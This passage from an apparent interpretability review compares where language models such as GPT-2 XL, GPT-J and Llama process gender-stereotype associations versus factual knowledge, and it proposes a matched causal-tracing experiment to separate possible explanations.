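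In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) present the most serious challenge to the original account. They ran 2,000 facts through each of two models and held the vectors at the subject's name fixed from a chosen layer upwards. If the model still gave the right answer, the higher layers did not need to process the name further. On average, this was true by layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, although a few facts needed processing until layer 15 or 20.

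Hochman and colleagues then searched for a set of layers that was sufficient for the answer and in which every layer was necessary. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen, the search also found a different set that worked, and its last layer was usually much later in the model. They conclude that no single layer holds a given fact, and suggest that this is why tracing predicts so little about where edits to facts succeed. They don't know whether the models use these later alternatives in normal operation.

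Stereotypes, like facts, may have alternative layers that can supply an association if the usual ones fail. A peak in the lower layers would then show only where "nurse" normally acquires its female association.

### Comparing the two traces in the same models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are the best models for a comparison because researchers have traced both kinds of prompt in them, using ten-layer windows each time. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

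| | Facts (Meng and colleagues) | Gender (Cai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Subject only | Every token |
| Score | Probability of the correct answer | Absolute gender gap |
| Total effect | 0.186 | 0.229 |
| Main MLP peak | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | Last occupation token, lower layers |
| Main attention peak | Final token, centred on layer 32 | Final token, upper layers |
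| Other MLP contribution | None reported | Around layer 35 |

The gender peak is earlier than the factual peak, but we can't tell by how much because Cai and colleagues don't name its layer. The extra noise probably doesn't explain the difference, since the factual peak didn't move when Meng and colleagues added noise after the subject.

The evidence for a difference is weaker in GPT-J. Both studies describe an early MLP effect at the last subject token, but neither gives the exact layer in the text.

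Llama models show no clear difference between occupations and facts. The occupation traces point to layers 0–5 in LLaMA 7B and 1–5 in Llama 3 8B, and Hochman and colleagues found that facts are ready by about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, Trinley and colleagues had most success swapping an occupation's stereotype at layer 8. These methods measure different things, since the earliest sufficient layer can be well below the one where an intervention works best. Still, the results give no reason to think that Llama models associate "nurse" with a gender in earlier layers than they associate "Angela Merkel" with a language.

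### Short words and long names

The gender peak in GPT-2 XL comes earlier, possibly because occupations are often short, common words, while the subjects of factual prompts tend to be names that span several tokens.

Causal tracing itself would then shift the factual peak to later layers. Suppose a researcher adds noise to "Space Needle" and restores the first-layer activation at "Needle". That activation contains little or nothing about "Space", so it can't identify the building. Restoring the activation at "Needle" helps only in layers where attention has already brought information about "Space" to that position in the clean run. A single-token word like "nurse" doesn't have this delay, because its first-layer activation already identifies the whole word.

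Hochman and colleagues held all the tokens of the name fixed, not just the last one, and found that facts were available early, as this explanation predicts. However, they used different models from Meng and colleagues.

The delay could be long in GPT-2 XL. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, models with learned absolute position encodings, such as the GPT-2 family, take 5 to 10 layers to join the tokens of a word, while models with rotary encodings, such as GPT-J and LLaMA, take 1 to 5. If the length of names is the main cause, the gap between the two peaks should be larger in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-J.

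Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, make it possible to compare many kinds of subject in GPT-J. They tested whether a simple formula could replace everything the model does between the subject and the answer:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here *s* is the residual stream at the last subject token in some layer, and *o* is the vector from which the model predicts the answer. *W* and *b* come from averaging the model's local behaviour over eight examples, and the constant β corrects for underestimating the slope. The researchers also inverted the formula to find a change to *s* that should produce another answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, and checked whether the model then gave that answer. The table shows the layer at which this worked best, with the number of different answers in brackets.

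| Subject | Best layer in GPT-J (28 layers) |
|---|---|
| Occupations | Gender (2): 4; age (2): 5; workplace (24): 5 |
| First names | Gender (2): embedding; religion (5): 4; birthplace (8): 7 |
| Countries | Language (14): 1; capital (24): 3; currency (23): 3; largest city (24): 10 |
| Famous people | University (69): 4; sport (5): 6; native language (30): 6; father (968): 8; instrument (6): 9 |
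| Companies | Headquarters (163): 6; chief executive (287): 6 |

Country names are common and usually short, and the best layers for three of the four country relations are 1–3, below the best layer for the gender of occupations. The workplace of an occupation is general knowledge with 24 possible answers, yet its best layer is only one above that for gender. Both results suggest that the best layer depends more on the kind of subject than on whether the answer is a stereotype or a fact.

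But these layers are only rough guides. A country's capital and its largest city are often the same place, yet the best layers for these two relations are 3 and 10. The result for occupations and gender rests on very few words. Each trial used eight of the 19 occupations as examples, and GPT-J gave the expected gender for about ten of the remaining 11. The edit then worked every time at layer 4, so it may have worked just as well at other layers. The formula applies to the residual stream and doesn't separate MLP layers from attention.

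### Two possible answers

The gender gap compares only two words, whereas "Seattle" competes with every other city. A faint female signal at "nurse" could put "she" ahead, while an equally faint signal for "Seattle" would leave no city clearly ahead. The gender trace might therefore show recovery in layers where the factual trace still shows little.

The best layers in GPT-J offer some support. Across the 46 relations for which Hernandez and colleagues list a best layer, the averages are as follows, counting the embedding as layer 0:

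| Number of possible answers | Relations | Average best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3–6 | 7 | 5.9 |
| 7–31 | 20 | 5.2 |
| 32 or more | 15 | 7.6 |

The relations with two answers have the lowest average, but there are only four of them and three concern gender, so the effect of the number of answers is hard to separate from the effect of gender.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, test more directly whether a faint signal is enough. Using OLMo-3-7B, they measured how prominent an answer was in the subject's vector before the prompt had mentioned any relation, and compared this with how often the formula from Hernandez and colleagues reproduced the model's answer. Across 28 relations, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.74. The formula exceeded the prediction from prominence by the most on the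 gender of first names, where it did 29 percentage points better. They explain that people aren't chiefly known for their gender, but the formula has only two answers to choose from. They left out occupations, and measured whether an answer is easy to decode rather than how early it appears.

"He" and "she" are also very frequent words, which might help separately. Rohweder and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.11) between the frequency of the answer token and how well the formula worked. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that determiners and prepositions become the model's top prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs do. Pronouns may behave like determiners and prepositions, but the result concerns the position where the model predicts the word, so it could explain why "she" emerges early at "because" but not why MLP layers would matter earlier at "nurse".

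### Sentences that already call for a pronoun

After "The nurse laughed because", a pronoun is likely whatever the occupation, so the word "nurse" only has to affect which of two pronouns is more likely. The factual prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" also determines what kind of word comes next, in this case a city name. The prompts differ mainly in the number of possible answers, since there are many more city names than pronouns to choose from.

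Early effects also occur when the model isn't predicting a pronoun. Hernandez and colleagues used answers such as "man" for occupations and still found the effect at layer 4. Xu and colleagues found the early MLP peak in GPT-2 medium for words such as "soft" after "girls". For race, the MLP layers that stood out ran from layer 0 to layer 10, about twice as far as for gender. The method and model were the same for both, so the depth apparently depends on the words or associations involved.

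A related possibility is that the model produces "she" after "nurse" through something like grammatical agreement, as it produces "books" rather than "book" after "these". A clear peak can't settle this, because *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) finds that agreement between determiners and nouns is concentrated in a few neurons, just as facts are.

### "King" as an intermediate case

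"King" resembles "nurse" in all the respects considered so far. It is a short, common word, and the sentence requires one of two pronouns as the answer. But its gender is part of its meaning, so the association between "king" and "he" is closer to a fact than to a stereotype. If the early site were specific to stereotypes, the effect for "king" should peak somewhere else.

The trace of LLaMA 7B suggests that the early site is not specific to stereotypes. Limisiewicz and colleagues thought that the upper region conveyed less definitional gender, so they evidently saw a strong definitional signal in the lower region, at the occupation word. However, "king" and "nurse" are similar in more than one way, and the trace can't show which similarity is responsible for the early site.

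The effect for "king" might even peak at a lower layer than the effect for "nurse". In GPT-J, the best layer for the gender of first names is the embedding, before any MLP layer has run. If the embedding of "king" is equally informative, the lower MLP layers contribute less.

### A matched experiment

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same subjects two endings, one that leads to a pronoun and one that leads to a fact. Hochman and colleagues already pair names of the same type and length, such as "Angela Merkel" and "Bill Gates". These two people differ in both gender and native language, so swapping one name for the other can test both. The other examples here are invented.

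| Subject and swap partner | Pronoun ending | Factual ending |
|---|---|---|
| nurse / lifeguard | "The nurse laughed because" (she / he) | "The nurse works at the" (hospital / beach) |
| king / nun | "The king laughed because" (he / she) | "The king lives in the" (palace / convent) |
| Madonna / Mozart | "Madonna laughed because" (she / he) | "Madonna was born in" (Michigan / Austria) |
| Angela Merkel / Bill Gates | "Angela Merkel laughed because" (she / he) | "Angela Merkel grew up speaking" (German / English) |

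The subject has to come first in every prompt so that the activations at "nurse" are identical under both endings, since information only flows forward. If the layer 5 MLP matters for the pronoun but not for the workplace, the difference must come from how later positions use its activation at "nurse".

The procedure would be:

1. Choose dozens of pairs per row, with the same number of tokens in both subjects and a single token for each answer. The first three rows should use single-token subjects.
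2. Swap one MLP output at a time at the last subject token. Then repeat with small windows, and with all the tokens of the longer names.
3. Score every prompt by the difference between two logits, the original answer's and the swap partner's. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) scores facts in a similar way, for example with "Virginia" against "Milan" as the location of a Virginia road.
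4. Keep only pairs for which both unpatched prompts clearly favour their own answer, and compare the layers at which the average effects peak.

The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Long names delay the peak | "Angela Merkel" peaks later than the single-token subjects under both endings, and less so when all its tokens are swapped |
| Two possible answers bring the peak forward | Pronoun endings peak earlier than factual endings in every row |
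| Stereotypes have their own site | "Nurse" with a pronoun ending differs from all the other prompts, including "king" |

Scoring two candidates doesn't make a factual question a two-way choice for the model, since "beach" still competes with every other workplace. Two more endings for "nurse" would help identify the cause of the early peak. "The nurse's gender is" keeps gender and the two answers but removes the pronoun. An ending that leads to "young" or "old", with a swap partner of a different typical age, keeps two answers but removes both the pronoun and gender. If only "because" produces an early peak, the pronoun is responsible. If the gender ending also produces one but the age ending doesn't, the cause is gender itself. If all three do, the cause is probably the small number of answers.

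GPT-2 XL and GPT-J would be good models to start with because traces already exist for them. They also use different position encodings, so any delay caused by long names should be larger in GPT-2 XL.
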